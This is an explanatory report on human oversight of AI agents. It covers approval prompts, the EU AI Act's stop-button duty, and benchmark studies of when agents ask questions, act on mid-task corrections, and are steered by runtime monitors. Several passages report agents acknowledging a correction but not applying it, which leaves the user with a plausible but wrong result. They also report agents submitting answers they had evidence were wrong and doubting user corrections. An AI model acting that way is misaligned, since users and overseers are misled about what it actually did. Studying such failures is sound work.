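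An approval prompt is the only option in the table with no losses, because the deletions can't begin until someone allows them. It would also have guarded against the failure Yue reported. Her instruction to wait existed only as text in the context, where compaction could drop it. A rule in the program that pauses before each delete command still applies no matter how often the software summarises the conversation.

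Approval prompts take up the owner's attention. Asking about each email would require a thousand prompts, so in practice she would get one per command, and each approval would allow 250 deletions at once. The prompt should therefore include the number of emails affected and a list of them, since she can't tell what she is agreeing to from a command that trashes "everything old".

### The stop button in EU law

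Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation, or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the exact measures depend on the system and its risks.

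A chat message fits that wording poorly, because the procedure has to bring the system to a halt and the model may not obey the message. Cancellation fits better, but the article doesn't define a safe state, which is the difficult part for an agent. If a payment agent stops after sending the money but before recording the payment, it has halted, but few people would call that safe. A cautious provider would make the stop procedure cover background processes and sub-agents, and report which actions had finished and which were still open.

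The duty covers only high-risk systems, which the Act divides into two groups. The first group is stand-alone systems used for purposes listed in Annex III. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions biometrics, migration and access to essential services. The second group is AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

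The venue workflow and an agent that tidies its owner's inbox would not normally belong to either group, but an agent that screens job applicants would, even if it ran on the same software. The duty depends on what the system is for, so an agent can pay deposits and send emails without any legally required stop function.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay didn't change the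 content of the human-oversight duties for Annex III systems.

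## Do agents ask at the right moment, and is the answer worth the wait?

A developer can require approval before a deposit or a deletion, but cannot write a rule for every detail that an instruction leaves out. The agent has to decide whether to stop and ask about those details. A question takes up the organiser's attention and may delay the workflow, so it is worth asking only if the answer should improve the result enough to justify the interruption.

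This idea is older than LLM agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, credit Eric Horvitz, who wrote in 1999 about mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the next step. Horvitz argued that the program should use decision theory to choose between acting and involving the user. For an agent with a best guess, the rule is to ask if

$$p\,L > A + w \cdot \max(0,\; W - F)$$

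p is the chance that the guess is wrong, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess. A is the loss from interrupting the person, W is how long the answer takes, F is how much of that time the agent can fill with other useful work, and w is the loss from each hour of waiting that the agent can't fill.

Suppose the organiser takes four hours to answer a question, and the agent has one hour of other work to do while it waits. If an interruption costs €10 and each hour of delay costs €20, every question costs €10 + 3 × €20 = €70.

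| Question | Chance the guess is wrong | Loss if it is | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ceiling include tax? | 30% | €2,700 (the deposit) | €810 | Yes |
| Rows or round tables? | 20% | €250 | €50 | No |
| Sort the shortlist by price or by distance? | 50% | €2 | €1 | No |

If the agent had three hours of other work instead of one, a question would cost only €30, and the one about tables would be worth asking. But being unsure isn't enough to justify a question. If the hall costs €20,000 before tax, it costs €23,800 with tax, and both prices fit the ceiling, so the answer about tax is worth nothing.

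*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds that too many questions wear down the person's trust, an effect that is harder to quantify. The hardest number to estimate is p, because an agent that has misread the job will tend to put it close to zero. Most of the research therefore tests whether models notice that they are missing something.

### How often do models ask?

Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could already do and removed a detail or two from the instructions. When they ran agents on the altered tasks, the agents always failed at some, had mixed results on some, and worked out the missing details themselves on others. The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that knew the removed details and answered only questions about them.

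The table covers two of the three task sources: MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3).

| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | MCP-Atlas: solved without → with questions | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | SWE-Bench Pro: solved without → with questions |
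|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

On the same software tasks, one model asked questions in four out of five runs and another never asked. GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking on these tasks, but it asked more than it needed to, since the agents could work out the missing detail themselves in about a third of the tasks. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 gained about as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each question helped it less than half as much.

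A sentence in the prompt changes these rates a lot. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. The gain is the increase in the average share of each task completed.

| What the prompt says about the user | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
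| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting in a live session, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Compared with saying nothing about the user's availability, telling the agent that the user was available led to 55 more questions and raised the score by half a point. Telling it that the user was very busy led to 62 fewer questions but lowered the score by 6.6 points. For this model and these tasks, questions beyond about 186 did little to improve the score. Developers could run the same comparison on their own workflow to decide how to describe the user to the agent, which is a better basis than the trial and error behind Magentic-UI's description.

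Pu and colleagues found that vague wording in an instruction, such as "the file", often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while leaving the detail out altogether may make the gap easier to notice. An organiser who asks for "a suitable hall" may therefore get fewer questions than one who doesn't describe the hall at all.

### Gaps that appear during the work

In LHAW, the gap is in the instruction, so an agent could in principle find it before starting. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), most gaps appear only once the agent has begun. The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Each contains three to five "blockers", gaps that only a person can fill. For instance, one query asks for a count of "quick pit stops", but nothing in the database defines "quick".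 Other blockers are ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions. Annotators rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by guessing or searching.

To check whether agents find the gaps by working on the task, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the database. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of what it needs to know.

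The agent asks through a tool. Behind the tool, another model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns either the answer or the words "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{all blockers}}$$

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

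Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four questions addressed a blocker, so its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

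These are the results on the database tasks for models from early 2026:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55% | 14% | 22% | 86% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 32% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 45% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 58% | 91% | 39% |

None of the four models solved more than 10% of the software tasks when it had to ask for missing information, compared with 67–85% when it was given everything at the start. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary engineering practice that they fill gaps in code with plausible defaults instead of asking.

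The fall from 91% to 39% makes the agent's asking look worse than it was, because a run succeeds only if the agent resolves every blocker. With four blockers and a 61% chance of finding each, an agent finds all four in 0.61⁴, or about 14%, of its runs. The chance that at least one of three runs succeeds is then about 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. If the agent found 80% of the blockers, that chance would rise to about 79%. This estimate is rough because real blockers and runs aren't independent, but it suggests that modest improvements in noticing gaps can greatly increase how often agents finish the work.

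An agent may also notice a gap and not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues classed 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's failed database runs as failures to pursue the right goal. In eight of them, the model submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. It had the tool for asking in all of these runs.

Ask-F1 is stricter than a person in one respect, because the tool answers at most one blocker per question. If the venue agent asked the organiser "Does the ceiling include tax, and should I look outside Bonn?", she would answer both parts.

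#### Newer models and training

Models have improved a great deal at this during 2026. Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in early December with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, up from 9.7 for GPT-5.4. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks solved. They are a weaker measure of restraint, since a model can solve more tasks by asking more questions.

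Agents are still better at doing a task than at getting the information it requires. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the fully specified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, according to Scale Labs, but scored 57.0 on HiL-Bench. The two results are only roughly comparable, because half of HiL-Bench is database work and the model ran in a different agent program for each test.

Training can teach models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of each run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training, it asked better questions, found more blockers and solved more tasks it hadn't seen. Training only on database tasks also improved results on software tasks, and vice versa. The tests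 used only 30 tasks in each domain.

The reward contains a hidden price for the person's attention. With four blockers, a question that hits a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, 0.55 in all, and a miss costs 0.1. Asking pays whenever the chance of a hit, x, satisfies

$$0.55\,x > 0.1\,(1 - x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x > 0.15$$

A model that learned this reward perfectly would ask even if five out of six questions were useless. That may suit a developer at a keyboard, but it would annoy an organiser who gets the questions on her phone. Whoever trains an agent for her could raise the penalty.

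### When does an answer come too late?

An agent can ask the right question after it has already done the work that depended on the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) measures the effect of this delay. The researchers turned off the tool for asking on 84 altered tasks from LHAW and had a program insert the missing detail as a user message at a set point in the run, in words such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". Because the agents hadn't asked for the detail, the experiment is strictly speaking about in-situ interventions, but it shows how the value of the information changes with time.

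The program inserted the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model needed when it had complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues compared these runs with runs that never got the detail and runs that had it from the start. They also sorted the tasks by whether the missing detail was a goal (what the agent should produce), an input (the data or file it should use) or a constraint (a rule or limit). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

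| Missing detail | Never told | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Told from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through a run helped almost as much as telling it at the start, but by 30% most of the benefit had gone. These runs last only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. In practice the agent has to ask about the goal before it does anything else. On the third benchmark, a simulated company called TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made no clear difference.

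The paper's results don't support its abstract's general claim that a clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, the clarifications of goals, inputs and constraints in the table all helped, even 90% of the way through the run. On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal late made no difference, and clarifying an input late did worse than no clarification by about two cases in 28, which could be chance.

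The theory behind the experiment suggests why the benchmarks differ. Gulati and colleagues define commitment, C(t), as the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail, and they propose that

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1 - C(t)\bigr)$$

where V is the value of the answer. The bound assumes that an agent can't undo those actions. An agent that repairs code usually can, since it can rewrite a file, and this would explain why late answers kept much of their value there. Some of the software tasks also needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes the effect of timing look smaller than it is.

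In the venue workflow, the agent can repeat a search but can't easily undo the deposit, so an answer loses most of its value once the agent has paid.

Late answers waste work even when the task succeeds. On the TheAgentCompany benchmark, when the answer came 10% of the way through a run, the agent had taken no actions that an agent with complete instructions would have skipped. When the answer came at 90%, such actions made up 22% of the work so far. Some of them were probably useful exploration, so 22% is an upper limit on the waste.

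Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves whether and when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asked at the best time. But their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and they observed the models' questions on TheAgentCompany, where an early answer about the goal hardly helped. The models seem to ask late, but the study doesn't show how much that hurt their results.

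### Working and searching while the question waits

Besides guessing or asking, an agent can often look for the answer. The catering agent doesn't know whether the organiser wants wine, but it may find out from her emails about last year's conference. Wang and colleagues model this choice for a group of agents that can all ask the same person.

Each task has some work that doesn't depend on the missing detail, and it ends when that work is done and the detail is known. Time runs in periods. In each one, an agent can search, do a unit of work or wait. It can submit its question at any time and keep working or searching while the question is pending. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

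$$\sum_i \left( w_i C_i + c_i N_i^S + \kappa_i N_i^Q \right) + \eta N^H$$

For task i, C is the number of periods until the task finishes, Nˢ the number of searches, Nᵠ the number of questions submitted, and Nᴴ the number of answers the person gives. Their weights are w per period of delay, c per search, κ per question for the interruption when it arrives, and η per answer for the person's effort.

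A failed search makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and each search finds it with probability α when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance that a search succeeds falls from 30% on the first search to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2% on the next five. An agent with nothing else to do should keep searching while its question is pending as long as q(k)(η + w/a) > c, where q(k) is the chance of success after k failures and c is the burden of one more search. The left side includes η and w/a because a successful search saves the person's effort and the expected wait. With w = η = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. It should ask at once if the burden of interrupting the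 person, κ, is 1.5, but only after three failed searches if κ is 8.

One would expect an agent with other work to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues show that the opposite can be true. Suppose a delay, an interruption and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the organiser is available half the time. The emails contain the answer with probability 0.5, and one search settles whether they do. These are the expected total costs in their model:

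| | Nothing else to do | One unit of other work left |
|---|---|---|
| Search first, ask if that fails | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask first, search if she isn't available | 3.30 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should check the emails, because it would otherwise sit idle. An agent with menus to compare should ask the user, because she may answer while it compares them, and checking the emails would take time it needs for the menus. The better policy therefore interrupts her more, raising the probability that she has to answer from 50% to 75%.

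This only works if the agent can continue after asking. An agent that asks through LangGraph's `interrupt` or BMW's human proxy has to stop, so it can't withdraw its question or search while it waits. Wang and colleagues recommend interfaces that allow both.

#### Which question should the person answer first?

Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents are waiting, no priority score based on each question's own urgency is always right. In their example, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which only the person can resolve, B should come first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C.

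Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs. For any two tasks, they calculate the penalty added when the tasks share one person instead of each having their own. If the person is available half the time and two tasks with delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period need only their questions answered, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy adds up these penalties and picks the plan with the lowest total for each period.

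They compared it with four simpler policies on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks:

| Policy | Average cost above the best possible |
|---|---|
| Pairwise Coordination Policy | 0.07% |
| Same method, but each task ignores the others | 1.24% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 43.1% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% |

For small groups of tasks, most of the improvement comes from simply weighing whether to search, work or ask. Also accounting for the other tasks in the group adds about 1%. This second step matters more as the group grows, and it saved 12% with 48 tasks.

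Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with real agents, which used GPT-6.1 Sol to choose suppliers for a scripted manager with an unstated maximum delivery time. When the manager was available in only a quarter of the periods and searches were cheap, the pairwise policy cost 27% less than always asking. When the manager was always available and searches were expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely between groups.

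The penalties in these experiments are invented, and the policy needs an estimate of how often the person is available. When that estimate was 0.2 too low, the policy did slightly worse on average than the version that ignores the other tasks. A larger limitation is that the agent in this model never acts on a guess, and its answers and searches are never wrong. The model can therefore help decide whether the catering agent should try the emails or the organiser first, but not whether it should order the wine without checking. The language models in HiL-Bench and LHAW mostly went wrong by guessing.

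### Running time and waiting time

Many deployed systems can tolerate some delay. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Of 53 deployed systems, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. Only five of the 20 teams needed real-time responses, including some that build voice agents. The others often automated jobs that would take a person hours, such as preparing requests for insurance approval.

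The survey asked for the maximum "end-to-end result latency", which could include the time spent waiting for an answer or only the agent's running time, so these figures don't show how long a system can wait for a person. Some of the people interviewed said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. That comparison applies to running time, and most of the advantage is gone if the agent stops to ask a question and a colleague takes an hour to reply.

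Suppose the venue agent needs 20 minutes of running time and has three questions, and the organiser takes 40 minutes to reply to each message.

| What the agent does | Running | Waiting with nothing to do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one question at a time and stops for each | 20 min | 120 min | 140 min |
| Does the same with a model that is twice as fast | 10 min | 120 min | 130 min |
| Asks all three at once and stops | 20 min | 40 min | 60 min |
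| Asks all three at once and does 15 minutes of other work meanwhile | 20 min | 25 min | 45 min |

Sending the questions together saves 80 minutes, compared with 10 from doubling the model's speed. Agents can't always ask everything at once, because many gaps appear only during the work, as HiL-Bench showed. As a reasonable compromise, the venue agent could ask about the goal before its first search, then collect smaller questions while it works and send them together before the first action it can't undo.

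## Do agents act on corrections that arrive mid-task?

The organiser writes that the conference will have 180 guests instead of 150. The program adds her sentence to the venue agent's context at the next step boundary, but by then the agent has filtered the halls by 150 seats and compared their prices. To act on the correction, it has to redo that work with the new number.

InterruptBench, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tests whether web-browsing agents act on corrections that arrive mid-task. It starts from 165 tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's admin pages and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task's instruction to be incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote a message correcting it. The message is an addition that supplies a missing detail, a revision that corrects a wrong one, or a retraction that drops a requirement. The flawed instruction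 and the message together mean the same as the original task, so the original answer can still be used for scoring.

The researchers first ran each agent on the flawed instruction and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that length, inserted the message and let the agent continue. They measured success with

$$SR(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[\tau_i \le k]$$

where N is the number of tasks and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent took after the message before it solved task i. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so SR(k) is the share of tasks solved within k actions of the message.

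For additions, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did later. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved without and with the message, calculated from the paper's task counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
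| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Additions hardly changed the number of actions, but the models wrote more text. Haiku produced 1,699 more output tokens (word fragments) per task, a 44% increase, while Sonnet produced 671 more and Opus 138 more. Haiku wrote much of its extra text on tasks that it failed with or without the message. Revisions and retractions saved Opus work, probably because without the message it kept pursuing an instruction that couldn't succeed.

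### Work left over from the old instruction

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent accepted a correction and still got the answer wrong. It had to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. It entered downtown Pittsburgh as the start on the directions page and clicked "Go". The user then wrote that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in the city.

In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the "From" field, so it reported times for the old route. The user may not notice this error, because the agent has confirmed the change and the times look plausible. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the site recalculate the route before reporting the difference.

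*TellOnce* (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents, which may acknowledge a correction, or even repeat it in their plans, and still fail to apply it in the finished work. Some agents put completing the immediate task ahead of the user's preference.

The problem is stale state, meaning anything the agent set or computed from the old instruction that remains after the correction. In the venue workflow, changing the guest count to 180 affects the seat filter on the booking site, the shortlist, the catering prices and perhaps the deposit. She doesn't mention any of these in her message, so the model has to work out what depended on the old number.

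The program could do part of this job. The BMW planner already lists which tasks depend on which, so when the number of guests changes, the program could rerun the hall search and every task that depends on it. It could also show the organiser the inputs that produced a result, copied from the tool call. Asking the model to state those inputs is a weaker check, because it could write "180 guests" next to a price it computed for 150.

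An agent's information can also go out of date when the person changes the work directly. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests this by having a simulated user edit the code that an agent is repairing. The edits conflict with the repair, and the agent gets a message that the user made them. The agent has to notice that the file no longer matches what it read earlier.

### How much of the gain is just the information?

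Each message contains something the agent needs for the right answer, so part of Opus's rise from 13% to 55% comes from having that information, and the rise doesn't measure how well Opus handles an interruption. Separating the two would require a third run in which the agent gets the complete instruction at the start, and the paper doesn't report one. If Opus solved 60% of the tasks in that run, getting the information late would lower its score by only five points, but if it solved 90%, the drop would be 35 points.

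Gulati and colleagues did include such a run in their experiment on late clarifications. On software repairs, agents lost almost no performance when the missing goal arrived early.

InterruptBench also includes tasks where the first instruction has several flaws and the user sends up to three messages to fix them. Opus solved 5% of these tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Again, more messages mean more information, so the rise doesn't show that agents cope well with repeated interruptions. DeepSeek went from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. The paper suggests that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop is only one task out of 165.

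The retraction tasks have a different weakness. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent that doesn't get the message should answer wrongly, yet Opus solved 30% of these tasks without it. In those cases, either the extra requirement didn't affect the answer or the agent ignored it. Retractions are therefore the best place to look for harm, because there were more successes that the message could turn into failures. With the message, Opus failed 6 of the 50 tasks it had solved without the message, and Mistral failed 10 of 21. Some of these failures are probably ordinary variation between runs.

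The paper also varied when the message arrived. Opus solved 47% of the tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came 80% of the way through. The paper concludes that large models can make good use of late messages while smaller ones get worse. However, its results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on all five websites at three of the four message positions. This is almost certainly a copying error, and it leaves little support for the claim about smaller models.

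Newer benchmarks avoid some of these problems. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice assistants on 20 scenarios, each with a version in which the user changes nothing and versions in which the user adds a task, withdraws one or changes the priorities. The unchanged version shows what the assistant can do when it knows everything from the start. *Async-RBench* (2026) scores an agent's response to each event separately from whether it completes the task, so a missed event shows up even when a capable agent still produces a good final result.

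### Small corrections and interrupted workflows

Agents may be better at changing a finished result than at changing course halfway through. In *DeskCraft*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents on desktop software, including video editing and 3D modelling programs. In 152 of the tasks, a simulated user sends further messages. Depending on the task, these arrive after a set number of steps, when the agent asks a question, or when it reports that it has finished.

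GPT-5.4 solved 27.6% of these interactive tasks and Kimi K2.6 solved 25.7%. Both did best when the user gave a concrete correction to a result, worse when the user interrupted a workflow, and worst when the agent had to ask for missing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents can make a limited edit but struggle to keep track of their progress while repairing a plan. That fits the Randyland case, where the agent needed to go back to an earlier step.

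The groups are small, though, with 17 corrections, 21 interruptions and 32 tasks that require a question. In the corrections group, a single task changes the score by about six points. The groups also contain different tasks, so the interrupted workflows may have been harder.

The results don't show that user messages make tasks harder overall, either. The interactive tasks came from the benchmark's medium and hard levels. Without messages, GPT-5.4 solved 41% of the medium tasks and 10% of the hard ones, so its 28% on interactive tasks is within the range one would expect even if the messages didn't make them harder.

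DeskCraft also has a useful way to keep a correction in front of the model. For the Kimi agent, the program presents a new message as the "highest-priority update" for one step, then adds it to a list of requirements that the model rereads at later steps, with a rule that newer requirements replace older ones. The model would then keep seeing the organiser's correction as tool results accumulate, although the list has a size limit.

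A person may also interrupt an agent with a separate task and expect it to return to the original one afterward. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this for agents that navigate through a space. The agent has to complete the new task and then resume the original from wherever it has ended up. Completing the new task doesn't show that the agent can resume the original.

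### Corrections in the middle of reasoning

Most agent products hold a user's message until the running step ends, so the model never receives it while reasoning. The model might handle the message badly if it arrived sooner.

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested whether models act on mid-task corrections in maths and programming problems. They altered each problem so that it led to a wrong answer and interrupted the model's reasoning 10% to 90% of the way through. They then inserted a correction that restored the original problem and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

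The most common error was what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt. In one programming problem, a correction changed the minimum score from 0 to 1. The model reread the problem, saw the original 0 and began to question the correction, although its system prompt had told it to expect updates. When corrections were inserted 30% of the way through, roughly 80% of the errors that followed involved self-doubt. gpt-oss showed very little self-doubt.

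Adding a short passage to the inserted text, written as if it were the model's own reasoning, removed the loss on the easier maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. The passage included the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." Sending the correction as a new user message worked slightly worse than inserting it into the reasoning with this passage. A program should add such a sentence only to messages from the user's own session, since it is meant to make the model trust whatever comes with it.

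After a correction, gpt-oss doesn't have to start again. On programming problems, it never needed more than 110% of its original reasoning, even when the correction came late.

Hurrying a model can also backfire. When Wu and colleagues inserted a request to answer faster, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave wrong answers, which lowered accuracy on hard problems by up to 30%. When they forced a model to stop reasoning, it sometimes kept reasoning in its answer, which could then be ten times as long as usual. An organiser who hurries the agent might therefore get a worse shortlist, or wait at least as long for it.

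These were mostly small open-weight models working on self-contained problems without tools. Providers of closed models generally don't let outsiders insert text into the model's reasoning, so Wu and colleagues could only approximate the test for one closed model.

### What a well-timed correction can gain

Some systems replace the person watching the agent with a program, so researchers can test corrections on hundreds of runs and compare different kinds.

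Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built such a system, LivePlan, for agents that repair software. Before each action runs, fixed rules check for ten warning signs, such as repeating an action, editing code before locating the bug, or spending many steps in the same phase. For the more serious signs, LivePlan blocks the action, up to five times in a row. It then sends the agent either a standard message or a stronger model's advice about the next step.

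Liu and colleagues compared LivePlan with an adviser that reviewed the run every five steps, whether or not there was a warning sign. These are the results on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model running the agent | Solved alone | Solved with advice every five steps | Solved with LivePlan | Successes lost: every five steps / LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | 16 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | 11 / 2 |
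| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | 17 / 7 |

"Successes lost" counts the tasks that the agent solved alone but failed with advice. The two methods rescued similar numbers of failed runs, 99 with regular advice and 92 with LivePlan, but regular advice lost 44 successes and LivePlan lost 11. LivePlan's advantage therefore came mainly from losing fewer successes.

Some of the gain is luck, because an agent that fails a task once may solve it on a second try. Liu and colleagues checked this by keeping only the tasks on which the unaided agent got the same result twice. On those tasks, LivePlan's gains were 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 points, compared with 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 on all tasks. The smaller figures may be too low, since the check also removes borderline tasks, where advice probably helps most.

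*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sends a single correction instead. It blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the project's source code, which typically comes about 60% of the way through a run. A separate model then reads the work so far and writes a repair plan, and the agent continues with that plan in its context. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plans for an agent running on a small Qwen model, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the agent program. In one of these programs, PAUSE solved 65.0% of the tasks and LivePlan solved 61.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

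Patel and colleagues also tested what the correction has to contain. They restored each of 223 failed runs to a point shortly before the first edit and let the agent continue.

| What the agent received | Failed runs it then solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 (4.0%) |
| A prompt to reconsider its last reasoning step | 13 (5.8%) |
| A plan from its own model | 12 (5.4%) |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 (13.9%) |
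| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35.4%) |

Giving the agent a good alternative helped, but telling it that it might be wrong did little more than letting it try again. If this carries over to feedback from people, "Look for halls with step-free access and at least 180 seats" is a much better correction than "Are you sure about this hall?"

The timing of the plan mattered less than its content. On 161 failed runs that could be restored at every position, the agent solved 43 when the plan came after 20% of the actions, 56 at the usual point and 50 after 90%. The results at the other points did not differ significantly from those at the usual point. However, the agents could still undo their work, as in Gulati and colleagues' software tasks.

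### When a correction turns success into failure

Wrong advice can ruin a run. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the adviser checked the run every five steps. By step 10 the agent had opened the file with the bug, but the adviser concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring, which it did for five more steps. The adviser suggested a repair after step 15, but the agent had already decided to finish and left the bug in place.

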